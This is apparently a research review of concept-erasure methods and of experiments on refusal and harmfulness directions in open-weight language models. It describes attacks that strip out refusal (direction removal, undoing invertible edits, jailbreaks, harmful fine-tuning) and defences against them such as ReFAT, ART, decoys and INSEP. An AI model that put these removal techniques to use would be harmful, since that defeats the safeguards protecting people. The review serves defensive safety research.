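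Running LEACE before density matching improves the results. Without LEACE, density matching at rank 50 left gender accuracy at 69.0% and profession accuracy at 67.9%. With LEACE, at rank 350, gender accuracy fell to 67.4% and profession accuracy rose to 72.7%. But the ranking of methods doesn't hold for every dataset. On the tweets, FaRM and KRaM both cut dialect accuracy to 53.7% and kept sentiment accuracy at 73.9%, while density matching after LEACE reached only 57.2% and 70.2% at rank 15. Saillenfest and Lemberger attribute this weaker result to their method's linear projection, which has to delete many dimensions to remove a concept that the model encodes nonlinearly.

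All of these leakage figures are lower bounds, because a better probe might find more. FaRM's developers reported 55.6% gender accuracy on Bias in Bios, but Saillenfest and Lemberger got 58.8% when they reimplemented it. Akbari and colleagues then tested earlier methods, including FaRM and KRaM, with several kinds of nonlinear probe and used the result from the most accurate one. Even the best of these earlier methods left gender accuracy 8 points above chance on frozen BERT vectors, and 14 points above chance when they first fine-tuned BERT to predict professions. Different implementations may account for part of the disagreement, but when an eraser's original paper reported almost no leakage, later papers have tended to find more.

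There is still no standard probe. *MANCE* (2026) introduces another nonlinear eraser and defines a new neural network to measure leakage. Simai and colleagues used probes with five hidden layers, trained each one three times and kept the highest accuracy. They argue that the single-layer network common in earlier work understates leakage. They also tested their own method with other kinds of probe. On tweets labelled by whether they mention another user, a four-layer network recovered dialect with 52.9% accuracy, but a simple nearest-neighbour classifier reached 57.3%, against a baseline of 50.1%. For each method, they trained five versions and reported the one with the best trade-off, which is generous because an attacker would face whichever version the developer released.

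Erasure seems to reduce task accuracy less in more capable language models. Akbari and colleagues ran Obliviator on vectors from BERT, GPT-2, Llama-3.2-1B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B. GPT-2 resembled BERT, while the two newer models kept more profession accuracy at the same level of leakage. With profession labels, they described the loss on DeepSeek as mild and took it as strong evidence that the trade-off reflects what a particular model has learned, and not necessarily a link in the real world. Later measurements by Simai and colleagues are less encouraging. At 57% gender accuracy on DeepSeek, Obliviator kept at most about 70% profession accuracy, down from 85% before erasure, while the conditional autoencoder kept 76%.

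Part of the trade-off can't depend on the model. Akbari and colleagues skewed the tweet data so that one dialect made up 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones, and Obliviator lost more sentiment accuracy as the skew grew. They attribute this to biased estimates of dependence, but Zhao and Gordon's bound also applies. If the two sentiments are equally common and the test data have the same skew, the error rates in the two dialect groups must sum to at least 60 percentage points for any classifier that sees only a representation with dialect fully erased. Its accuracy cannot exceed 70%, however good the language model is. Harmfulness and topic may be at least as closely associated in some areas of dangerous knowledge as sentiment and dialect are in these data.

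### Leakage within a diagnosis

An audit of the whole population can also miss leakage within groups, as the chest X-ray study by He and colleagues shows. They had 19,237 images from a New Zealand hospital and wanted to hide chest tubes, which reveal past treatment, from anyone using the images to diagnose a collapsed lung. Of the 1,423 images with a tube, 88% also showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the images without one.

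Someone who knew only the diagnosis could therefore guess who had a tube, with an AUROC of

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12(0.88-0.11)\approx 0.886.$$

After LEACE, attackers who saw only the image vectors reached 0.804. When He and colleagues also gave the attacker the diagnosis and scored it only on pairs of patients with the same diagnosis, it reached 0.771, compared with 0.870 without erasure and 0.5 if nothing leaked. The vectors therefore still revealed something about tubes beyond what the diagnosis reveals. A common audit, which compares the 0.804 with the score from the diagnosis alone, would miss this leakage.

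Most of that 0.771 comes from nonlinear patterns, since a logistic attacker reached only 0.606 in the same test. The variant of LEACE that equalises averages within each diagnosis made almost no difference to the strongest attackers, which still reached 0.767. It preserves the diagnosis better than LEACE, but it isn't a defence against a neural network. Results were similar for the 85 pairs of facial attributes, where LEACE left between 91.5% and 97.3% of the original within-class leakage, measured as the amount by which AUROC exceeds 0.5.

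One defence, which performs the same operation as Oracle LEACE, made matters worse. It uses each patient's label to subtract the average difference between patients with and without tubes. That difference comes partly from the tube and partly from the collapsed lung that usually goes with it. Among patients with the same diagnosis, only the tube's part is present, so subtracting both overshoots and creates a new difference in the opposite direction. Depending on the image model, this raised a neural network's AUROC within diagnoses by 0.066 to 0.142 compared with no defence.

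### From gender to harmfulness

Nearly all of these experiments erase gender or a stand-in for race. Comparable tests on harmful requests or hazardous knowledge appear to be rare or nonexistent. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) instead uses LEACE to erase information about whether text is politically inclined. Its appendix describes LEACE as reducing prediction of a concept to random chance, but that holds only for linear probes, a limitation that would matter a great deal in a safety claim.

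The closest test concerns toxicity. Simai and colleagues took final-layer vectors from Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model, as it read prompts that were either clearly toxic or clearly not. Newly trained probes identified the toxic prompts with 86.8% accuracy (chance is 50%). After the conditional autoencoder rewrote the vectors to steer the model, probes still recovered the original label with 77.1% accuracy. The same method was much more effective at erasing gender. Some of the remaining accuracy is unavoidable if the vectors are to preserve the prompts' content, since topic alone allows 71.4%. Toxicity is also an imperfect proxy for danger, because insults are toxic but mostly harmless, and a request for help with a pathogen can be polite.

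The toxicity test included an attacker who knows which edit the developer used. A rival method, which matches the averages and covariances of the two classes, seemed to hide toxicity better than the autoencoder, with probe accuracy at 71.3% rather than 77.1%. But its edit is invertible, and once the attacker undid it, accuracy rose to 84.9%, almost as high as for untouched vectors. The autoencoder compresses each vector into 512 numbers and has no inverse, so accuracy stayed at 77.1%. Anyone who publishes an edit along with a model's weights should expect this attack.

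These experiments leave out several other things that an attacker with the weights can do. The standard design gives probes one vector per text, but an attacker can read every token at every layer. The texts are also fixed in advance and resemble the ones used to fit the eraser, whereas an attacker can write new ones. Most importantly, the experiments don't change the language model's weights after erasure, which an attacker could do. *LEACE* suggests building concept scrubbing into training and raises the possibility that the model would then learn to encode the concept nonlinearly, but leaves that experiment to future work.

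## Experiments on how models represent refusal and harm

Unlike the experiments in the previous section, work on refusal usually changes a language model's representations while it runs and records what the model then writes. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction mediates refusal in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Removing the direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Later researchers have questioned whether this is the only refusal direction, and whether it is closely related to how models recognise harm.

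### What an intervention shows that a probe cannot

A probe may predict refusal from a pattern that the model doesn't use, such as prompt length, so researchers change the representation to see whether the output changes too. This test is more convincing if refusal rises and falls with the size of the change.

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, ran such an experiment on eight chat models from four families, the largest with 27 billion parameters. They had noticed that one alarming word can trigger a refusal even if it has nothing to do with the request. To find out what such words have in common, they appended 24 of them to 96 prompts, paired each with a neutral word of similar length ("bomb" with "garden"), and compared the model's representations just before its reply. For prompt $p$ and word $w$, the difference splits into four parts:

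$$D_{pw}=\mu+A_p+B_w+I_{pw}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the same for every prompt and word, $A_p$ depends only on the prompt, $B_w$ only on the word, and $I_{pw}$ on the combination. In the model used to develop the method, $\mu$ accounted for 30% of the squared length of these differences and $B_w$ for 15%. So different harm words push the representation in much the same direction, that of $\mu$.

The first test was correlational, like a probe. In every model, how far an inserted word moved the representation along $\mu$ predicted the rise in refusal better than movement along at least 997 of 1,000 random directions did. The second test was an intervention. Adding 1.5 times $\mu$ to ordinary prompts raised refusal by 4 to 39 percentage points, depending on the model. Subtracting the same amount from prompts that contained a harm word lowered refusal by 9 to 28 points, undoing 41% to 92% of the increase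 the word had caused. Adding or subtracting half as much had a smaller effect in the same direction.

A large enough disturbance might change a model's refusals just by disrupting its output in general, so Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with random directions. Random vectors of the same length as the real one moved refusal by at most 2 points. That comparison is a little unfair, because most random directions may have little effect on a model. The researchers therefore lengthened the random vectors by a factor of 1.7 to 4.7, until they disturbed the model's output on benign prompts as much as the real vector did. The random vectors still moved refusal less than the real vector in every model.

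This is good evidence that the direction influences refusal, but other things may influence it too. In the Llama model, more than half of the word's effect remained after subtracting the vector, though subtracting a larger multiple of it might have removed more.

In the same experiment, the difference at the harm word's position was mostly specific to that word and barely predicted refusal. The shared shift appeared later, just before the reply, and late feed-forward networks produced 73% of it in the development model. An edit at an early layer would therefore act before most of this refusal signal forms.

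### Zero does not mean "no refusal"

Direction removal sets a representation's component along the refusal direction to zero. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, object that nothing makes zero the natural value for "no refusal". They measure refusal from a reference point $x_0$ instead:

$$\alpha(x)=\frac{r^\top(x-x_0)}{\|r\|^2},$$

where $r$ is the difference in means and $x_0$ is the average harmless representation. A function with a constant term like this is called affine. On this scale, harmless requests average 0 and harmful ones average 1.

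In the two-number example from the start, plain direction removal puts every request at −0.28 on this scale, while LEACE puts each group's average at 0.5 if the groups are the same size. Linear probes fail after either edit. But if the model's later layers triggered a refusal whenever the value exceeded 0.4, the model would refuse nothing after direction removal and would refuse a typical request from either group after LEACE.

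Marshall and colleagues tested the affine version on ten open-weight models, including Llama 3 70B, and found that it controlled refusal more consistently across prompts than adding a vector did. In a recurrent network rather than a transformer, simply removing the direction produced gibberish, while the affine version produced coherent text. They also ran preliminary trials with LEACE, which did not improve results and often made them worse, but they did not establish why.

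These results challenge the idea that refusal is a linear function of the representation, but they are consistent with refusal being one-dimensional, because the affine version still uses a single direction.

Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026), in *Refusal Beyond a Single Direction*, found a similar problem with INLP, which deletes directions until linear probes fail. On five open-weight chat models, deleting the INLP directions suppressed refusal less than deleting the difference in means, but flipping each representation to the opposite side of those directions worked about as well. Deletion left representations between the harmful and harmless clusters, while flipping moved them into the opposite cluster. Rocchetti and Ferrara suggest that models encode the absence of a concept differently from its opposite. Another possible explanation is that refusal has a cutoff somewhere between the clusters,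 and erased requests sometimes land on the refusing side.

The ranking of these edits is not very stable. Rocchetti's preliminary write-up from three months earlier, *Removing refusal in LLMs* (2026), found that deletion generally removed refusal and that flipping often damaged the output.

### Counting directions

INLP also gives high estimates of the dimension of refusal. *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) extracted 22 refusal directions and removed them cumulatively. The number of removals needed before the model stopped refusing varied by type of request, and was among the highest for physical harm and harassment.

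The number 22 probably reflects how INLP works more than how the model represents refusal. For gender in BERT, INLP needed about 100 directions to do what one well-chosen direction did. Rocchetti and Ferrara found that a few leading INLP directions kept most of the effect on refusal, with almost no loss in the model's ability to predict ordinary text. Rocchetti also reports in a write-up that the first INLP direction was close to the difference in means. The variation between kinds of harm is more interesting because a single direction with a single cutoff wouldn't obviously produce it, though requests that start further above the cutoff might just need a larger push.

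Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) posed a more direct challenge in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. They counted a vector as a refusal direction if adding more of it made refusal steadily more likely, and removing it made the model answer harmful requests without changing its behaviour on harmless ones. They searched for such vectors by optimisation instead of taking averages, and found cones of refusal directions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. A cone here is the set of all mixtures, with no negative weights, of several vectors at right angles to each other. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model tested, though more of the directions in them failed as the dimension grew. Larger models supported larger cones.

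Removing the difference in means also lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, by 3 to 8 points in seven models. Removing the optimised directions instead reduced that loss by about 40% on average, so the difference in means captures something besides refusal.

Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal. A cone can't show that by itself. Suppose a representation has three numbers, harmful requests sit at (1, 0, 3), harmless ones sit at (0, 0, 0), and the model refuses only when the first number is high. Take two directions at right angles:

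$$r_1=\big(\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2},\ \tfrac12\big),\qquad r_2=\big(\tfrac12,\ -\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2},\ \tfrac12\big).$$

Removing $r_1$ moves the harmful requests to (0, −1.41, 2), and removing $r_2$ moves them to (0, 1.41, 2). Either way, the first number becomes zero and refusal stops, while harmless requests stay where they were. Adding either vector raises the first number and brings refusal back. Every mixture of the two with positive weights meets the same conditions, so this model has a two-dimensional cone of refusal directions even though its refusals depend only on the first number.

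Wollschläger and colleagues applied a stricter test. They found that removing one direction weakened another in later layers even when the two were at right angles, possibly because later layers compute one from the other. They therefore looked for directions whose removal leaves each other's strength unchanged at every layer, and found several that still suppressed refusal much more than random vectors did. This is better evidence for separate mechanisms, though removing $r_1$ or $r_2$ also leaves the other's component unchanged. In Gemma 2 2B, trying several directions from a cone on each prompt also worked better than making the same small number of attempts with one direction, which suggests that different directions matter for different prompts.

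### Whether a model refuses, and how

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. Some concerned safety, such as hate speech or help with crime. Others concerned requests that were incomplete, that the model had no means of carrying out, or that assumed it had a body. They tested three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two directions (1 if identical, 0 if perpendicular) was typically between 0.4 and 0.6, though several pairs were close to perpendicular.

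Adding any of these directions had nearly the same effect on how often a model refused. The test set contained equal numbers of prompts that the model had refused and answered. On Gemma, each of the 11 directions raised refusal from 50% to at least 92%, for harmful and benign prompts alike. The wording of the refusals varied with the direction. For example, directions from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, and some of the safety directions produced moral judgements. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions share a single control over whether the model refuses and differ mainly in how it refuses.

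The knob describes adding better than removing. On a pooled set of harmful prompts, Joad and colleagues measured the share of refusals that ended when they removed a direction:

| Direction removed | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| From one kind of refusal (lowest to highest) | 1–74% | 14–39% | 0–14% |
| From a mixture of all 11 kinds | 87% | 70% | 81% |

The difference between adding and removing a direction could arise even if the later layers read refusal along a single direction $g$. Adding a unit vector $r$ with strength $s$ raises the reading by $s\,(g^\top r)$. If $r$ has any positive component along $g$, a large enough $s$ will produce a refusal, so large additions hide the differences between directions. Removing $r$ lowers the reading by $(g^\top r)(r^\top x)$, which also depends on how far the request's activation $x$ extends along $r$. Removing a direction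 taken from one kind of refusal may therefore have little effect on another kind. The success of the mixed direction suggests that the kinds share a large component.

Joad and colleagues looked for that component using sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each representation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. They found a small core of features that many kinds of refusal share, and a longer list of features specific to a topic or style. *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, a 2025 study of how safety fine-tuning changed Llama 3 8B, similarly found one dominant direction that governs refusal and several smaller ones with distinct roles. *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* reports that a direction extracted from English prompts carried over to other languages in a test covering 14 languages.

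Refusal seems to have more than one dimension, but one shared component accounts for much of it. The way developers train models may partly explain this. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) compared the differences between representations of refused and harmless requests with the changes that training on refusals makes to representations. The differences and the changes had similar average directions and nearly the same effective number of dimensions. If a model learns to refuse from thousands of nearly identical sentences, we might expect its refusals to lie close to one direction.

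Almost all of this evidence comes from models that answer immediately, and Zhang and colleagues switched off reasoning in the models that had it. Many newer models write out a chain of thought before answering. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond a Single Direction* that the chain of thought disrupts simple steering of refusal, so the single-direction account may fit current reasoning models less well.

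### Recognising harm without refusing

Researchers usually compute the refusal direction from harmful and harmless requests, so it could represent harmfulness, the decision to refuse, or both. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separated the two by examining harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. Representations at the last token of the user's request clustered by harmfulness, while those at the end of the full prompt, after the formatting tokens that follow the request, clustered by whether the model was about to refuse.

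Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals can't distinguish the two directions. Zhao and colleagues therefore followed each request with a question about whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as possible answers. The model normally answers "No" for a harmless request. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", as if the model now classed the request as harmful, while adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No".

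The result for the harmfulness direction is more informative than the one for the refusal direction. Refusals typically begin with "No", so the refusal direction might favour that word whatever the model's assessment of the request. But the two directions had opposite effects on the same question, which would be hard to explain if they represented the same thing. *HARC* (2026) also found that the similarity between them varies with depth. In Llama 3.1 8B they diverge most in the late layers, and the general structure appeared in five model families.

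Because the two signals are separate, a model can stop refusing a request while still representing it as harmful. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusal, suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal strong. Fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests reversed their behaviour but barely changed the harmfulness signal. A detector built on that signal in Qwen2 caught 75% of jailbreaks that relied on persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model made to detect harmful content.

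Translation can have the same effect. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) translated 385 harmful prompts and matched harmless ones into languages with different amounts of training data. Llama 3.1 8B failed to refuse about 8% of the harmful prompts in the best-resourced languages and over 70% in the less-resourced ones. In most of these languages, linear probes still separated harmful from harmless prompts well, with AUROCs of at least 0.85. In some of the languages with the least data, the probes fell to near chance in the late layers, so the harm signal had weakened there too.

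These probes may overstate how well the models recognise harm. Each harmless prompt was a copy of a harmful one with the dangerous phrases replaced, and the probes already did well in early layers, so they may have detected vocabulary rather than harm. In the dose-response study, the representation of a harm word at its own position barely predicted refusal, so a vocabulary signal can be very different from a refusal signal. Zhao and colleagues' intervention is stronger evidence that models use a harmfulness signal.

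A model's knowledge is separate from its representations of refusal and harm. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave two models 3,668 questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, first as open questions and then as multiple choice. The models refused many of the open questions but almost none of the multiple-choice versions. They chose the correct letter about as often when they had mostly refused the open version as when they had never refused it.

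Epifantsev and colleagues also removed the refusal direction and found that the probabilities of the answer letters stayed essentially the same. This is weaker evidence that the knowledge remains than the accuracy on refused questions, because in Llama 3.1 8B there was little of the direction to remove. The multiple-choice questions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.035 with it, close to the 0.03 of benign prompts.

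### What this means for erasing or protecting these features

Linear guardedness is a poor measure of both attacks on refusal and defences against them. Someone can stop a model refusing without erasing refusal in the sense of the linear theorem. After a constant shift to the model's representations, a linear probe can detect refusal as well as before, but every request may now fall below the model's own cutoff for refusing. An edit can also defeat all linear probes and leave the model refusing every request.

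Several refusal directions are only mildly reassuring for a developer. They would protect refusal if some kept working after others were removed, but many seem to act through a shared component. If training created that component, different training might spread refusal more widely. The next section covers attempts to do this.

The harmfulness signal seems more robust than the refusal signal, but the evidence comes from attacks aimed at refusal. An attacker could use LEACE to hide harmfulness from a linear detector, and its guarantee would hold on the data used to fit it. Most attackers would have no reason to do this. A company that runs its own model can use the signal to help block harmful requests, but once the weights are public, a detector built on it has the same weakness as any other filter.

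Developers themselves have little reason to erase a model's representation of harmfulness. Complete erasure would leave the model unable to refuse harmful requests selectively, and it wouldn't remove the model's dangerous knowledge. To remove that knowledge, a developer has to change how the model stores or uses it, and the refusal direction doesn't help locate where to make that change.

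## Experiments on protecting refusal against removal of its direction

LEACE is unsuitable for protecting refusal against direction removal. It would eliminate the difference in means that an attacker looks for, but it would also remove a signal that the model's later layers use to produce refusals. A defence has to hide the linear trace of refusal while keeping the behaviour.

Deleting the difference in means at a layer equalises the average activations for harmful and harmless requests there, whatever the developer did beforehand, so no defence can stop the erasure. The developer can only try to make refusal depend on something else, such as a nonlinear pattern or a signal that later layers recompute. Some methods train refusal to survive the removal, and others plant misleading signals for the attacker to measure. The newest method, INSEP, makes harmful and harmless requests overlap along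 the direction that the attacker would delete.

All of these defenses assume that the unprotected weights never became public. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, points out that an attacker who has the original model can use that instead. The experiments below use public models as stand-ins for models that a developer has yet to release.

### Training refusal to survive removal

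Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) trains models to refuse harmful requests even when the refusal direction is removed from their representations. In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on harmful requests paired with refusals, and removed the direction on a random share of those requests. They recomputed the direction every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests, because it shifts as the weights change. They also trained on harmless requests with helpful answers to preserve utility.

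After the refusal direction was removed, an ordinary Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers to 53.3% of test requests, while the ReFAT version did so for 10.4%. ReFAT lowered the rate from 85.6% to 21.1% for Mistral 7B and from 92.8% to 18.8% for Gemma 7B. Training on the same refusals without deleting the direction gave rates of 50.8% for Llama, 70.0% for Mistral and 44.2% for Gemma, so most of ReFAT's benefit on Llama and Mistral came from deleting the direction during training. The ReFAT version of Llama sometimes began its reply in a friendly tone and then declined.

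Kuo, Smith and Yadav (May 2026) reported in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that safeguards built to resist fine-tuning often fail against removal of the refusal direction. They proposed abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which runs this attack during training. Each step removes the refusal direction from a copy of the model's weights, computes a change that would make the edited copy less likely to produce harmful text, and applies that change to the original weights.

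ART reduced the success of direction removal from 99% to 65% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 93% to 49% on Gemma 3 1B. These rates aren't comparable with those for ReFAT, because Kuo and colleagues counted a request as answered if any of many variants of the attack worked. After ART, the Gemma model refused 11% of harmless requests, up from none. ART penalises harmful text from the edited copy but doesn't specify what it should write instead, which may explain some odd behaviour in later tests.

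A different approach changes the wording of refusals. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suspected that short stock refusals concentrate the refusal signal in one direction. This is consistent with the later finding that the geometry of refusal resembles that of refusal training. They fine-tuned three models on 4,289 harmful prompts with longer answers. Each answer gives a neutral overview of the topic, refuses, and then explains why. They also included 5,711 ordinary examples to preserve utility.

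| Model | Refusal after removal, ordinary model | Refusal after removal, extended refusals | Coherent replies after removal, extended refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20.7% | 92.7% | 89.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 15.1% | 90.9% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 13.6% | 96.7% | 96.2% |

These results are striking for such a simple change, but they may overstate how often the models refuse. The refusal score is the share of replies that a judge model rated safe, and an incoherent reply may well be rated safe. Up to 11% of the Llama model's replies could be incoherent ones that were counted as refusals.

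Removing the direction also damaged the extended-refusal models more than the ordinary ones. The Llama version's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 46.4% to 41.8%, while the ordinary model lost less than one point. Abu Shairah and colleagues think this suggests that refusal had become entangled with the model's general abilities. This helps defenders because the attacker ends up with a worse model.

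### Training that concentrates refusal

Robustness training can also make refusal easier to remove. Latent adversarial training (LAT) disturbs a model's hidden layers during fine-tuning so that it learns to behave well under disturbance. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) found that LAT concentrated refusal in Llama 2 7B, though they had expected it to spread refusal over more directions. The first two directions explained about 54% of the variance in the differences between representations of harmful and harmless requests in the ordinary model, and about 75% after LAT.

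After Abbas and colleagues removed each version's own refusal direction, the LAT version still refused 16.9% of harmful requests and the ordinary version 20.4%. The confidence intervals overlap, so LAT may not have made the model less robust, but it clearly didn't help. A version trained with noise only in the input embeddings refused 38.1%. The LAT version's direction was also the most damaging one to remove from the other two versions, as one would expect if training had concentrated refusal into a cleaner signal. These results come from one model and 100 pairs of prompts.

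*HARC* deliberately ties two signals together. It fine-tunes a model so that the directions for harmfulness and refusal both activate on harmful requests, because some jailbreaks suppress only one of them. If $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ are the cosine similarities of the representations with the two directions, each harmful request adds the penalty

$$\max(0,\,m-p_{\text{harm}})+\max(0,\,m-p_{\text{ref}}),$$

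which is zero only when both similarities reach the margin $m$. A matching term penalises positive similarities on harmless requests. The training applies the same penalties while the model writes its reply, since models often recognise harmful content as they produce it.

On Llama 3.1 8B, *HARC* cut the average success rate of four kinds of prompt jailbreak from 43.0% to 9.2%. It also lowered the rate of wrongful refusals on one test of harmless prompts from 10.9% to 3.5%. One kind of jailbreak still worked 29% of the time. Its prompts barely activate either direction, so the training had little signal to strengthen.

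*HARC* covers only attackers who write prompts and reports no test of direction removal. Fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples undid its protection. The method makes the two directions more alike in the layers it trains, so removing one would also remove part of the other. That could leave a *HARC* model more vulnerable to direction removal than an ordinary model, though nobody seems to have tested this.

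### Misleading the attacker's estimate

Other defences leave the refusal mechanism largely unchanged and interfere with what the attacker measures. Truong's method, AMRA, edits weights without training. It changes the matrices that write to the residual stream so that they replace the refusal component with a random vector, or alias. It then adjusts the matrices that read from the stream so that later layers receive roughly the same input as before.

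Truong measured refusal with a score that is higher when the model keeps more of its refusal behaviour. On Llama 3 8B, removing the direction cut the score from 10.0 to 5.7 without the defence and from 10.2 to 7.8 with it. On Gemma 2 9B, the intact model scored 7.1, and the score after removal was −16.0 without the defence and −1.3 with it. This is a large improvement, but the attack still did a lot of damage. The defence also reduced accuracy on school-level maths problems, from 56% to 34% on Gemma but by only 1.4 points on Llama.

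Linear disguises are weak because anyone can measure the new refusal direction in the edited model. If an edit applies a matrix $M$ to every representation at a layer, the measured difference in means simply changes from $\delta$ to $M\delta$. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, tried several linear defences of their own and found them brittle. For example, when they rotated the refusal direction, direction removal still succeeded 68% of the time.

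Their preferred defence, known as DDO, therefore uses a nonlinear signal. It takes over a few feed-forward neurons that contribute little to the model and makes them respond to refusal. If $a$ is the strength of the refusal signal in a neuron's input, the neuron writes an amount proportional to

$$a^2\,\sigma(\beta a)$$

along a decoy direction at right angles to refusal. Here $\beta$ is a positive constant and $\sigma$ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. When $a$ is strongly negative, the neuron writes almost nothing. When $a$ is large and positive, doubling it roughly quadruples the decoy. Harmful requests therefore produce a large decoy signal that dominates the difference in means.

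Muhamed and colleagues prove a bound on how closely the attacker's direction can match refusal. For a plain difference in means, let $D$ be the length of its decoy part, $s$ the length of the rest, and $r$ the length of the refusal component within that rest. Provided $D$ is larger than $s$,

$$\text{overlap}\ \le\ \frac{r}{D-s},$$

where an overlap of 0 means that the attacker's direction is at right angles to refusal and 1 means that it lies along refusal.

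Suppose the harmful and harmless averages differ by 5 units along the refusal direction and by 50 along the decoy. The bound limits the overlap to 0.11, and the true value is about 0.10.

But a small overlap doesn't guarantee that refusal survives. In the example, the difference in means is 50.2 units long, and a tenth of it, or 5 units, lies along refusal. That is the whole original gap, so removing the direction closes the average gap along refusal as completely as it would without the decoy. The bound doesn't cover differences that may remain between individual requests, or the possibility that later layers may rebuild the signal.

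In experiments, random decoy directions at right angles to the refusal direction barely helped. Removing the refusal direction still succeeded 72.3% of the time on Llama 3 8B, compared with 85.1% for the undefended model. Muhamed and colleagues therefore trained the decoys against a simulated attack, with extra loss terms to preserve refusals and harmless answers. This training lowered the success rate to 1.8%. The average success rate was below 10% in each of six model families. One training run took about two minutes on a single GPU. An automated tool for removing refusal succeeded 18% of the time on the defended Llama, down from 88.7%.

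### INSEP: making harmful and harmless requests overlap

Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, aim at the separation that makes the attacker's estimate useful. Let $p$ be the projection of a representation onto the difference in means, $U$ a batch of harmful requests and $S$ a batch of harmless ones. The separability ratio at a layer is

$$d=\frac{\big(\mathbb{E}_U[p]-\mathbb{E}_S[p]\big)^2}{\mathrm{Var}_U[p]+\mathrm{Var}_S[p]}.$$

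In the example from the start of this report, the two averages were 5 units apart. If each group has a variance of 1 along that direction, the ratio is 25/2, or 12.5. Moving the averages to half a unit apart and doubling each group's standard deviation would reduce the ratio to 0.25/8, or about 0.03. The model can't satisfy the objective just by shrinking every representation by the same factor, because the factor cancels out of the ratio.

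Reducing this ratio alone could destroy refusal, so the full loss has three further terms:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda_d\,\frac{d(\theta)}{d(\theta_0)}+\lambda_r\,\mathcal{R}+\lambda_c\,\mathcal{C}+\lambda_p\,\mathcal{P}.$$

Here $d(\theta)$ combines the ratios from several layers, $d(\theta_0)$ is its value before training, and the $\lambda$s are weights. The term $\mathcal{R}$ is low when the model still assigns high probability to the original model's refusals of harmful requests, and $\mathcal{C}$ is low when it still assigns high probability to the original model's answers to harmless requests. $\mathcal{P}$ rewards refusing even when the reply has already begun with words of agreement. Brugere and colleagues left out requests that the original model had handled wrongly, so that the training wouldn't reinforce its mistakes.

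Each training step starts with 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and keeps the 64 of each that are still easiest to tell apart along a chosen axis. It then recomputes the difference in means from those requests and updates a small set of added weights.

On Llama 3.2 1B, INSEP cut the AUROC along the difference in means from 0.997 to 0.488 on new prompts, which is no better than chance. But another linear probe still reached 0.999, so INSEP doesn't produce linear guardedness.

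A small example shows how both can hold. Let $x_2$ be random noise with variance 1, and let $x_1$ be the same noise plus 0.1 for harmful requests and minus 0.1 for harmless ones. The difference in means points along $x_1$, where the ratio is only $0.2^2/2=0.02$. Yet $x_1-x_2$ is always 0.1 or −0.1, so a linear probe that cancels the noise separates the classes perfectly.

Attacking the defended model by removing the direction that this better probe uses didn't work. The average harm score, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.036 after that removal and 0.032 after removal of the difference in means. The undefended model scored 0.395 and 0.540 after the same removals. Brugere and colleagues note that the better direction already separates the two kinds of request at the original model's first layer, so it probably tracks the content of the prompt rather than the decision to refuse. They don't identify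 what carries refusal in the defended model.

### How a broken model can look safe

The benchmark by Brugere and colleagues combines harm with measures of quality, because an attacked model that produces gibberish, refuses everything or dodges every question gives no harmful answers. It tests seven defences against five attacks on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Four of the attacks edit the weights to remove refusal, and the fifth leaves the weights unchanged. The defences are INSEP, ReFAT, ART, AMRA, a form of LAT, circuit breakers and Booster. Circuit breakers train a model to divert its representations of harmful requests, and Booster is a defence against harmful fine-tuning. The benchmark does not include extended refusals or decoys.

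The composite score is a product of three factors:

$$(1-\text{harm})\times\min(\text{coherence},\ \text{directness},\ 1-\text{over-refusal})\times\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{\text{MMLU}}{\text{MMLU}_{\text{original}}}\right).$$

Harm is a classifier's score for how far the attacked model complies with harmful requests. Coherence is the share of well-formed replies, directness is the share that address the question, and over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that the model declines. Taking the minimum prevents a model that refuses everything from scoring well just because its replies are fluent.

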